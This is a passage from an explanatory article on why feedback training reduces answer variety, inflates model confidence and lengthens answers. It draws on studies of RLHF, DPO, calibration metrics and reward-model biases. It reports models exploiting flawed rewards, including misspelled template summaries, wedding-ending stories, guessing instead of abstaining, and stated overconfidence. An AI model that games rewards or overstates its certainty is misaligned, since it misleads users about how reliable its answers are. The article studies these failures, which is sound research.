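The effect may be smaller than the worked example suggests. Answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity or organisation, and clear writing is probably also more predictable, so some of the estimated bias may be a reasonable preference for better writing. The units also don't match, because Zhang and colleagues measured typicality per token, but the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer. If the per-token figure is an average, an α of 0.57 is equivalent to 0.0057 for a whole answer of 100 tokens. With β at 0.1, that makes γ about 1.06, rather than the 6.7 that comes from putting 0.57 straight into the formula. Whole answers can differ enormously in probability, so even a γ of 1.06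 would tilt the model towards familiar ones, but much less than 6.7 would.

Typicality bias also predicts that a collapsed model will settle on whatever the base model already favoured. Paul Christiano suggested something similar in a 2022 comment on *Mysteries of mode collapse*. He thought fine-tuning might mostly teach a model to give its single likeliest answer, as it would at a temperature of zero, because that answer is the most likely to be acceptable. This fits many examples, but not the random numbers in the post. The numbers that text-davinci-002 favoured looked unrelated to those favoured by davinci or by code-davinci-002, which janus thought was its real base model. OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, so this is evidence against sharpening as a general account of collapse, but not against Zhang and colleagues' account of RLHF.

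A clearer counterexample is a summarization model that OpenAI trained too hard against a reward model. It wrote every summary to the same template, with misspellings such as "postponees" and "thoghtwise". No rater could have found those words familiar. The reward model had learned to score some odd text highly, and training pushed the summarization model to produce it. Christiano gave a similar explanation for the model whose stories all ended in weddings. Its reward model judged sentiment poorly and probably scored weddings as positive with more confidence than other happy events, so a wedding earned the highest score however the story began.

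Raters may also favour answers that are easy to judge. Early versions of ChatGPT wrote nearly all their poems in rhyming four-line stanzas, even when users asked them not to. When researchers gave GPT models 17 poems by Walt Whitman, who rarely rhymed, as examples to follow, only about a quarter of the resulting poems departed from the usual rhymed form. Gwern Branwen proposed that most raters can tell whether a poem rhymes but find free verse hard to assess, so rhyming poems won the comparisons. Nobody outside OpenAI has seen those comparisons, so his explanation remains a guess.

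### A reward for one answer at a time

Even raters who valued variety could not have rewarded it, because training maximises the average score of single answers. If a user asks three times for a story idea, a model that gives the same 8-point idea each time averages 8, while a model that gives three different ideas scored 8, 8 and 7 averages 7.7. The first model scores higher, although most users would rather have three different ideas.

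Christiano made this point in the same comment, writing that people's real preferences depend on the whole distribution of a model's answers because copies of the model are answering other requests at the same time. For instance, a user who picks the best of several replies gains nothing from duplicates. Because the reward cannot depend on that distribution, he thought it would be extremely difficult for a model to learn to vary its answers sensibly. He thought it might still happen with enough labels, but expected it to take orders of magnitude more.

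The KL penalty is the only part of the objective that depends on the whole distribution, and it penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model whether or not the starting model varied its answers usefully. How much variety survives therefore depends on how developers set the penalty. Another commenter noted that OpenAI had chosen the penalty's strength for WebGPT, a question-answering model, by asking people how factual the model's answers were. If raters had seen three story ideas from each version of the model, they might have chosen a setting that preserved more variety.

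Image generators also lose variety. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made generated images more alike late in training. They attribute this partly to rewards that score each image's quality separately, an explanation that does not depend on anything specific to language.

Christiano did not think the lost variety was always a fault. OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 to do what the user asked as well as it could, and for most requests that means giving the best answer every time. He acknowledged several exceptions, such as users who want to choose between drafts or need a plausible continuation of a text. He also doubted that the model was good enough to answer "probably" whenever a statement was likely but uncertain, and expected it to answer "yes" every time. He suggested that OpenAI offer both kinds of model.

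Other commenters saw more of a loss. One described a base model as a mixture of speakers with different goals, and argued that training on a single "goodness" score from raters leaves only the speakers who score well. Christiano agreed that a base model behaves roughly like this, but he did not think picking a goal at random from web text was a good way to respect the range of human aims. He preferred to let users choose the goal, or to train on a deliberate combination of several. Letting users choose works only if the model can still pursue other goals on request, and Dierking and colleagues showed that heavy post-training can damage this ability.

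### Rescaling the reward

If the objective causes the narrowing, changing the objective should restore variety. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this with a method they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It sets a threshold for good answers and picks as its anchor the good answer that the starting model gives most often. Every good answer then receives the anchor's reward plus a bonus:

bonus(y) = β × log(π₀(anchor) / π₀(y))

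The bonus is larger for rarer answers, and just large enough to make all the good answers equally likely in the exact solution. For the three poems that start at 50%, 30% and 20%, with β at 0.1, the bonuses are 0, 0.05 and 0.09, and each poem ends with a third of the probability.

MARA worked well on the random-number task. In many runs the model learned to give 1 and 2 about equally often and still learned the required format. The results were more mixed for a chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on real users' prompts. The table compares the starting model with models trained using RLOO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and two versions of MARA, one with the standard KL penalty and one with the reversed KL penalty.

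| Model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, standard penalty | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, reversed penalty | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA produced more varied wording and more distinct kinds of answer, and its answers scored higher on a reward model not used in training. But by the embedding measure, their meanings were no more varied than after ordinary training. A likely reason is that MARA evens out the probabilities of texts, not ideas, so ten paraphrases of one idea count as ten good answers. The result was similar on one drug discovery task, where a chemical model with MARA found about 4% more high-scoring molecules (6,834 against 6,569), but they covered no more structurally separate groups than before.

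These experiments support the view that the objective narrows a model, but they cannot show how much of the narrowing comes from raters. MARA replaces the reward of every good answer, which also removes any extra reward for being familiar.

To offset the advantage that common answers have during training, Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by how often the outcome appeared in the current group of samples. A model trained this way should produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions, two existing methods put most of their probability on one region, even with a bonus for exploration. The corrected method covered all four, and its distance from the target distribution was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for the others. On a four-dimensional grid, the distance fell by less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

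Counting outcomes is easy on a grid, but two chatbot replies are almost never identical. To use this method for conversation, a developer would first need a rule for when two replies count as the same.

### Asking for several answers at once

Users can recover some variety without retraining the model. In verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks for several answers and the probability of each, for example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". They reason that a collapsed model gives the most likely response to any prompt, which is a particular joke if the user requests one joke, but a varied set resembling its pretraining data if the user requests a distribution of jokes.

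For example, direct requests to name a US state produced California 95% of the time. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for states with probabilities, the average over ten trials was close to the frequency of the states' names in a large pretraining dataset, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

In creative writing, verbalized sampling produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied in meaning as direct requests did. Much of that gain came from asking for a list, as the average scores across models show. Higher scores mean more variety, up to a maximum of 100.

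| Task | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

A plain list achieved nearly nine-tenths of the improvement for jokes and about six-tenths for stories. A model that writes a list can see its earlier entries and avoid repeating them. But human judges saw a larger benefit from adding the probabilities. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of stories at 2.74 for direct requests, 2.76 for lists and 3.06 for verbalized sampling.

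Zhang and colleagues also report that verbalized sampling recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity. That figure comes from one model family, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, and one task, continuing poems. The base model's diversity score was 45.4. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO, or 23.8% of the base model's score. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at around 30 throughout post-training.

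This seems to contradict Karouzos and colleagues, who concluded from their study of Olmo 3 that developers and users cannot deal with the loss of diversity through changes at inference time alone, after training has finished. But the only such change they tested was turning off the written reasoning. They still asked for one answer at a time, never for a list or for probabilities. Their conclusion is therefore broader than their evidence, because weights that produce a narrow range of answers by default may still be able to produce others.

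Other results suggest that a suitable prompt can recover some of those alternatives. In 2022 janus found that text-davinci-002 gave a fairly flat spread of random numbers when it imitated a Python interpreter. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 split that it could not produce by sampling. But a diversity score does not measure whether the recovered answers are the ones the base model would have given. Five poems can differ from one another and still leave out most of what the base model would have written, and the test with US states covers only a short list of well-known names.

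The success of verbalized sampling is also weak evidence for typicality bias, the cause Zhang and colleagues set out to demonstrate. The method should help whenever a model's default outputs are narrow but it can still produce alternatives, whether the narrowing came from raters, the objective or the fine-tuning examples. A more direct test would be to estimate the bias, subtract it from the rewards, train a second model on the corrected rewards and compare it with the first.

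In the Tulu models, most of the loss of variety under direct requests came at SFT, before preference training began. Verbalized sampling did not fully restore the variety lost at that stage. Because SFT trains a model to imitate examples, neither a KL-penalised reward nor a rater's choice between two answers can explain the loss at that stage. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* attributes it to fine-tuning data that is much less varied than the pretraining data, and reports that the problem gets worse as models get larger. It proposes pretraining the model on documents paired with descriptions of their content, then preserving the broad range of learned descriptions during post-training.

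## Why does feedback training make a model's confidence less accurate?

Training that makes a model tell the same joke every time also makes it repeat the same answer to a factual question. Suppose "yes" is the right answer to 80% of questions of a certain kind, and the model cannot distinguish those questions from the rest. A base model might give "yes" a probability of 80% on each question. After feedback training, the model may give "yes" a probability close to 100%, although "yes" is still wrong for 20% of them.

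### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and the same holds at every other level of confidence. Researchers usually summarize miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the model's answers by confidence into groups, often ten, and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the answers. The table shows this calculation for 100 answers in three groups.

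| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 55% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.13, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 13 percentage points on average.

A low ECE does not guarantee that the confidence is useful. This model got 68 answers right, so it could reach an ECE of zero by assigning 68% confidence to every answer, but that would not help anyone decide which answers to check. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, penalizes this. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Assigning 68% throughout would score 0.218, while assigning 80%, 60% and 50% to the three groups would score 0.202.

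Confidence can mean the probability that a model assigns to an answer, which researchers read from its token probabilities or estimate by asking the same question many times. It can also mean what the model states in words, such as "I am 80% sure", which is the only kind most users see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can be well calibrated in one sense and badly calibrated in the other.

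### Two ways of scoring an answer

Pretraining scores a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. If "yes" is right 80% of the time and the model gives it probability q, the average score is

0.8 × log q + 0.2 × log(1 − q)

The average score is highest when q is exactly 0.8. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if stating the true probability earns the best average score, and the Brier score is also proper. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one is not proper, because its average, 0.8 × q + 0.2 × (1 − q), keeps rising until q reaches 1.

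| Probability of "yes" | Average log score | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.59 | 0.56 |
| 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.68 |
| 0.95 | −0.64 | 0.77 |
| 1.00 | minus infinity | 0.80 |

A model trained on the reward therefore learns to say "yes" every time. This raises the share of correct replies from 68% to 80%, which helps anyone who wants the best single answer. But the model now gives "yes" a probability of 1, and "yes" is still correct only 80% of the time, so the ECE on these questions rises from zero to 0.2.

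A KL penalty slows this down. The exact solution multiplies the odds of "yes", which start at 4 to 1, by exp(0.6/β), because "yes" earns 0.6 more than "no" on average. The probability of "yes" rises to 88% if β is 1 and to 99.9% if β is 0.1. As with lost variety, this happens even if the raters make no mistakes, and the mathematics behind it was available long before 2017.

Real networks need not reach the best possible log score, so the calibration of base models needs a further explanation. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes that pretraining probably finds any simple way to improve the score, including correcting miscalibrated confidence. For example, if a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering the probability of its favoured answers there would improve its score. The paper proves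 that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. It assumes that pretraining finds these adjustments, which also requires that the model can predict its own spread of answers before it writes the first word, since the adjustment has to begin there.

To test this, researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 experiments, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. In one family, based on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version with only SFT were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO. The scoring argument predicts this, because SFT uses the same log score as pretraining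 and DPO does not.

Written reasoning also made calibration worse, even in base models. On school mathematics, the most common of a base model's 50 sampled answers was almost always right, but too few of the 50 matched it, so the model was underconfident. Written reasoning, as well as rewards, might therefore make a current reasoning model's probabilities inaccurate.

### Before and after training

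OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the base model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007, which is close to perfect. After post-training, it was 0.074. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI used, so a loss of knowledge is unlikely to explain the change.

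*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had already reported that the probabilities of a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked badly miscalibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected them on three tests. The researchers tried this only as a quick experiment, and they warned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that changing the temperature could not correct.

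The scoring argument helps explain why temperature worked. If a model starts out calibrated on questions with two possible answers, training with a KL penalty adds (2p − 1)/β to the log-odds of an answer that is right with probability p. Unless p is close to 0 or 1, this is nearly the same as multiplying the log-odds by a constant, so temperature can largely undo it by dividing them by a constant. For example, if β is one third, training changes probabilities of 60%, 80% and 95% to 73%, 96% and 99.6%, and a temperature of 2.5 changes those to 60%, 78% and 91%.

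Adjusting the temperature helped a DPO model less in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), lowering the ECE from 0.195 to 0.113. Further fine-tuning designed to protect calibration lowered it to 0.024. A variant of that method lowered it only to 0.090 but gave more accurate answers. Training only on correct answers gave 90% accuracy but poor calibration, while training only to minimize the ECE brought it close to zero but cut accuracy to 25%, no better than random guessing. Calibration can therefore be restored after preference training, but the method also has to preserve accuracy.

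Training on rewards may not be the only kind of post-training that harms calibration. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 2 checkpoints on trivia questions and found that calibration was worse after every kind of post-training, including supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The log score is still proper in SFT, but it rewards a model for matching its training examples. If those examples state facts without hesitation, including facts that the model never learned, the model can match them well and still be overconfident about the world. The way confidence was measured may also explain some of the result. The researchers averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so a model that has settled on one way of phrasing its answers will look more confident even if it is no surer of the facts.

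One remedy is to have the base model assign probabilities to the trained model's answers. This lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of Olmo 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model from 0.212 to 0.027 on the trivia questions. On Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, the error fell from 0.440 to 0.230, so the base model's probabilities were still poorly calibrated there.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether the chat format could explain the less accurate confidence. Developers wrap each message in markers that show whether the user or the assistant wrote it, and earlier studies had tested post-trained models only in that format. On MMLU, six open base models had an average ECE of 0.06. Their post-trained versions averaged 0.19 without the chat markers and 0.22 with them, so most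 of the increase came from the training itself. The increase varied a lot between models. ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and from 0.06 to 0.42 in the smaller Gemma 3. Each comparison covers all of post-training, so it cannot isolate the effect of human feedback.

### Confidence in words

If training distorts a model's probabilities, a user can still ask the model how sure it is. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) estimated five chat models' probabilities from ten samples per question, and separately asked each model for an answer and the probability that it was correct. The table gives the ECE for both methods on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and on TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions.

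| Model | TriviaQA, sampled | TriviaQA, stated | TruthfulQA, sampled | TruthfulQA, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.409 | 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.405 | 0.386 |

The stated figures were usually better. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each often helped further, and on science questions it lowered ChatGPT's error from 0.234 to 0.065. Some information about uncertainty evidently survives training even when repeated samples no longer show it. On TruthfulQA, however, errors of 0.35 or more meant that the stated confidence was still of little use.

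Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got worse results for stated confidence. When they asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model for a percentage, its ECE was 0.41, compared with 0.11 when they used the probability it gave to the word "true". Their test was harder than that of Tian and colleagues because they asked about each question's four options in turn. Three of the four were wrong, so a model that assigns high confidence to every option scores very badly.

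The same study found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. The researchers placed identical answers in either the assistant's message or the user's, then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Placing the answer in the assistant's message raised average confidence by 16 points with the "true" method, 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases such as "somewhat high". Presenting a model's answer as the user's therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining. The researchers inserted every option, including ones the model would not have chosen, so the assistant's answers were not really the model's own. The gap may partly reflect a tendency to stay consistent with whatever the assistant has already written.

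### What reward models favour

The scoring argument applies to the probability a model assigns to an answer and doesn't predict how much confidence the model will express in words. Preference training shapes that wording more directly, because raters and reward models evaluate the text.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of quality. Models also overstated their confidence more after RLHF than before it. As one remedy, the researchers added explicit confidence scores to the comparisons used to train the reward model, so that the reward model would learn to favour high confidence only in good answers.

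An experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) shows that a reward model can penalise doubt heavily. One open reward model gave an average score of 4.0 to plain statements, 0.8 to statements with added certainty and −1.9 to hedged ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a plain statement should beat a hedged one in more than 99% of comparisons at these scores. Added certainty also lowered the average score by more than three points, so training on these scores would encourage plain assertions more than emphatic ones.

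People relied on plain statements 86% of the time, on emphatic ones 89% and on hedged ones 10%. A plain statement therefore has nearly the same effect on readers as an explicit claim of certainty. Raising the temperature, which had corrected probabilities in 2022, did not correct the wording. The models still used expressions of certainty more often than expressions of doubt.

### Tests that give no credit for doubt

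*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) blames the way the field grades its models, which may be a bigger problem than the raters. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right then has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, so developers who want high scores will end up with models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

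"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question include a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right loses one point on average, while one with a 95% chance gains half a point.

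Their argument about pretraining also shows that a well-calibrated model can still make many errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because it has no pattern to learn from. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would not be calibrated in the sense of matching the distribution of its training text. Some of a chatbot's false statements therefore originate before any feedback training, and post-training determines whether the model still guesses and how it words the guess.

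Experiments without any raters support this account. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the seven-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. A computer checked each answer and gave 1 for a correct one and 0 otherwise. On six other sets of questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's stated confidence rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The model got 46% of those answers wrong, so its ECE would have been the same if it had stated complete confidence every time. On HotpotQA, the ECE was 0.37 and the model got 37% of answers wrong.

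The starting model was also overconfident when it stated its confidence in words, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.53 on HotpotQA. Base models' probabilities are well calibrated, but the confidence numbers they write when asked need not be. Training lowered the ECE on HotpotQA mainly because it raised accuracy from 40% to 63%.

In both Kalai and colleagues' account and the scoring argument, the reward treats a lucky guess like knowledge. Kalai and colleagues' account describes how tests graded this way lead models to answer when they should decline. The scoring argument explains why training pushes the probability of the chosen answer too high. Biased raters are a third influence, mostly on wording. Benchmarks affect a model only through what developers do to improve its scores, so the grading account depends on choices that outsiders rarely see. The available experiments show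 that each influence can have an effect, but not how much each one contributed to a given chatbot.

### Rewarding calibration directly

If an improper reward causes the damage, a proper one should prevent it. Damani and colleagues asked the model to state a confidence q with each answer and changed the reward to

1 − (q − 1)² for a correct answer, and −q² for a wrong one

This reward is the ordinary reward for correctness minus the Brier score. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states confidence q, the average reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p². For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, stating 80% confidence gives an average reward of 0.64, while stating 100% gives 0.60. Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

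On HotpotQA, the new reward lowered the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy hardly changed, going from 63.0% to 62.1%. On the six other question sets, the ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.21, so stated confidence still differed from accuracy by 21 points on average. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. Asking it to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number helped, but the reward mattered more. A model given the same instruction but trained on correctness alone only reached an ECE of 0.34 on HotpotQA.

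A reward that combines correctness with a score for stated confidence has to balance the two. Under the Brier score alone, an answer given with an honest 80% confidence loses 0.16 points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence loses nothing. Damani and colleagues' formula removes this incentive to answer wrongly by adding a reward for correctness. If the log score replaces the Brier score, the added reward is not always enough. An answer with a 50% chance of being right then earns at best about −0.19 on average, so the model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0.

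Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe from this trick and found that models used it on real questions when the reward allowed it. They also connected Damani and colleagues' reward for accurate confidence with the penalties for wrong guesses that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. If each answer is graded with those penalties at every threshold t from 0 to 1, and counted as "I don't know" wherever the stated confidence is below t, then averaging the results with weights of 2(1 − t), so that low thresholds count for more, gives exactly the reward above.

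Other follow-ups change the training signal. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the right-or-wrong label with a target based on entropy, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. All these methods work best where somebody can check the answer. What counts as correct is much less clear for advice, summaries or essays, the tasks for which developers most need human judgements.

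### The leading models

Outsiders know little about how well calibrated the leading models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. OpenAI published a calibration comparison for GPT-4 in 2023, but such comparisons did not become standard practice.

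A model's guessing rate is how often it guesses instead of declining on the questions it does not answer correctly. This measures abstention, so it cannot substitute for a measure of calibration. A model that answers 100 questions with 20% confidence each and gets 20 right has a guessing rate of 100%, because it guessed on all 80 questions it could not answer, but it is perfectly calibrated. A model that declines 90 of the questions and answers the other ten with 99% confidence, getting seven right, has a guessing rate of only 3%, because it guessed on three of the 93 questions it did not answer correctly. But its confidence in the ten answers it gave was 29 points too high.

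## Why do feedback-trained models write long answers?

Feedback training usually lengthens a model's answers, even though reward models tend to give lower scores to expressions of doubt, which take extra words. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used RLHF to train a model on general questions, and its average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. Before training, the model answered a question about why adults don't roll off the bed with one sentence about muscle memory. After training, it wrote seven sentences, including a suggestion that some people choose to stay in the same position.

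### Raters and comparison data

OpenAI's early paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, partly to limit the effect of length, but its models still learned to write longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the rate at which raters preferred the largest model's summaries to the human ones by about five percentage points, to around 65%. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over one trained only on examples.

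Those raters had a reason to prefer longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. Their instructions didn't say how to weigh coverage against length. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI told raters to choose the summary that made better use of its length. Length then had no significant effect. OpenAI also capped the length of summaries, so the instruction may not be the only cause.

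Most preference datasets lean towards the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues checked how often the longer answer of a pair was also the preferred one:

- 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, where people compared answers to open-ended questions
- 59.6% in Stack, where the preferred answer to a technical question is the one with more upvotes on Stack Exchange
- 63.1% in RLCD, a set of conversations

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that the longer answer was preferred in 66% of comparisons in its test data from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. *RLCD* shows that the bias toward longer answers need not come from raters. Its developers prompted a language model to write helpful and unhelpful answers, then recorded the helpful ones as preferred without asking anyone to compare them.

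### From a small majority to a large one

Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters choose the longer one 60% of the time. This is the same split as for the grey cat's name, so the reward gap is again about 0.41. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 58. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model gives the longer one 98% of the time.

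Unlike a cat's name, an answer can always get longer. Suppose the reward rises by 0.41 for every extra 100 tokens, and the lengths of the starting model's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 tokens. In the exact solution, the lengths follow the same bell curve moved up by

reward per token × variance of length / β

which is 0.0041 × 2,500 / 0.1, or about 100 tokens. Halving β would double the shift. Real rewards don't rise in a straight line for ever, but the formula shows how a mild preference among raters can double the length of an answer.

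Reward models can also exaggerate the preference for longer answers before reinforcement learning begins. In WebGPT, the longer answer won only 55.7% of comparisons, but the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same question was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence in each comparison during training. Its confidence stayed low for most pairs, but where it was high, the model usually favoured the longer answer, and nearly all its confident mistakes came from doing so. Length is easier to detect than accuracy, so a weak pattern in the data can dominate the scores.

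### How much of the improvement is length?

Singhal and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models on each of the three datasets to find out what RLHF improved. They sorted the answers from before and after training into 20-token length groups and compared rewards within each group. If a model had learned to write better answers of the same length, rewards within the groups would rise. If it had only learned to write longer answers, more of them would fall into the higher-scoring groups, but rewards within each group would stay the same.

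They then repeated the training with a reward that ignored content entirely:

1 − |length / target − 1|

This reward is highest when an answer has exactly the target length, which was 120 to 250 tokens depending on the dataset. A panel of OpenAI models, standing in for human raters, compared the resulting answers with the SFT model's.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
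| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over SFT, ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks, because few answers from before and after training fell into the same length groups. With a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept answers shorter, the share was 15%. Stack's figure may be higher partly because its answers were already close to a length cap before RLHF.

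A reward that only counts tokens reproduced nearly all the measured improvement. The judging models' bias toward long answers can't fully explain this. On WebGPT, the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the SFT model. These averaged 141 tokens, more than the 118 that the length-only reward produced, but won only 48% of comparisons. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training gave 167 tokens and a win rate of 53%. The researchers suspect that the penalty prevents padding such as repetition, which is unlikely under the starting model, and so pushes the model to add description instead. On this account, length-only training does improve the answers somewhat, and the failure is that a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons could not do clearly better.

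DPO also lengthened answers on all three datasets, for example from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, so the problem doesn't require a separate reward model. But it does depend on what the comparisons reward. A short refusal is usually harmless, and when Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness, its scores fell slightly with length and RLHF with those scores did not lengthen answers.

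### When the longer answer is better

Another question in the same study was which mixture a strong magnet would separate. The SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After RLHF, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then explained at length why a magnet would not separate the glass, the cups, or the sand and salt. A rater would have good reason to prefer the second answer, but the comparison doesn't record whether the rater preferred it for the correct choice or for the explanation.

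Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that length matters mainly because longer answers contain more information. They asked GPT-4 to compare its ordinary answers with altered ones. Answers that repeated the same text three times lost more often than they won, and so did answers full of broad, unrelated detail. When the researchers asked for more detail, the longer answers won, and when they asked for concise answers, the shorter ones lost. GPT-4's choices therefore depended on more than length. But winning with more detail doesn't show that a user wanted the detail. In one case Hu and colleagues describe, GPT-4 chose a long discussion of whether a tweet was offensive, while people preferred a shorter one.

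*Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from quality more directly, by padding some answers with filler and cutting others short. A judge that rewards only length will choose the padded version over the original and the original over the shortened one. A judge that rewards completeness will also choose the original over the shortened one, but will reject the padding. All five language models in the study could usually identify the complete answer. Three of them also favoured padding, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference, while Claude scored −0.12.

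*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no length bias in 21 language-model judges, with none above 0.011. The study used one set of instructions and one benchmark, MT-Bench, and warns against generalizing. The difference between the two results probably depends on both the judges and how each team changed the lengths.

### Lists, jargon and vagueness

Length is one of several surface features that can earn a reward. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, vaguer or more flattering, trying to change nothing else. Because any rewriting by a language model can change an answer's style, they rewrote the originals too. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared these choices with those of four reward models and three language-model judges.

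The reward models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time and the more list-like version 89.5% of the time. They disagreed with people least about lists, because people liked lists nearly as much. They disagreed most about jargon and vagueness, going against the human majority in more than half of cases. Averaged over the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12), while reward models were more likely to choose it (0.36).

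In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained a list, the one with the list won 65.5% of the time. The corresponding figure for jargon was just 54.4%. The fitted reward models turned this slight preference for jargon into a much stronger one, much as they do with length.

Further training on pairs in which the worse answer had an exaggerated feature brought the reward models' choices closer to people's. Disagreements fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. They fell by only 3 points for length and rose from 13% to 17% for lists, because the models had already matched people well on those two features.

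### Evaluations that reward length again

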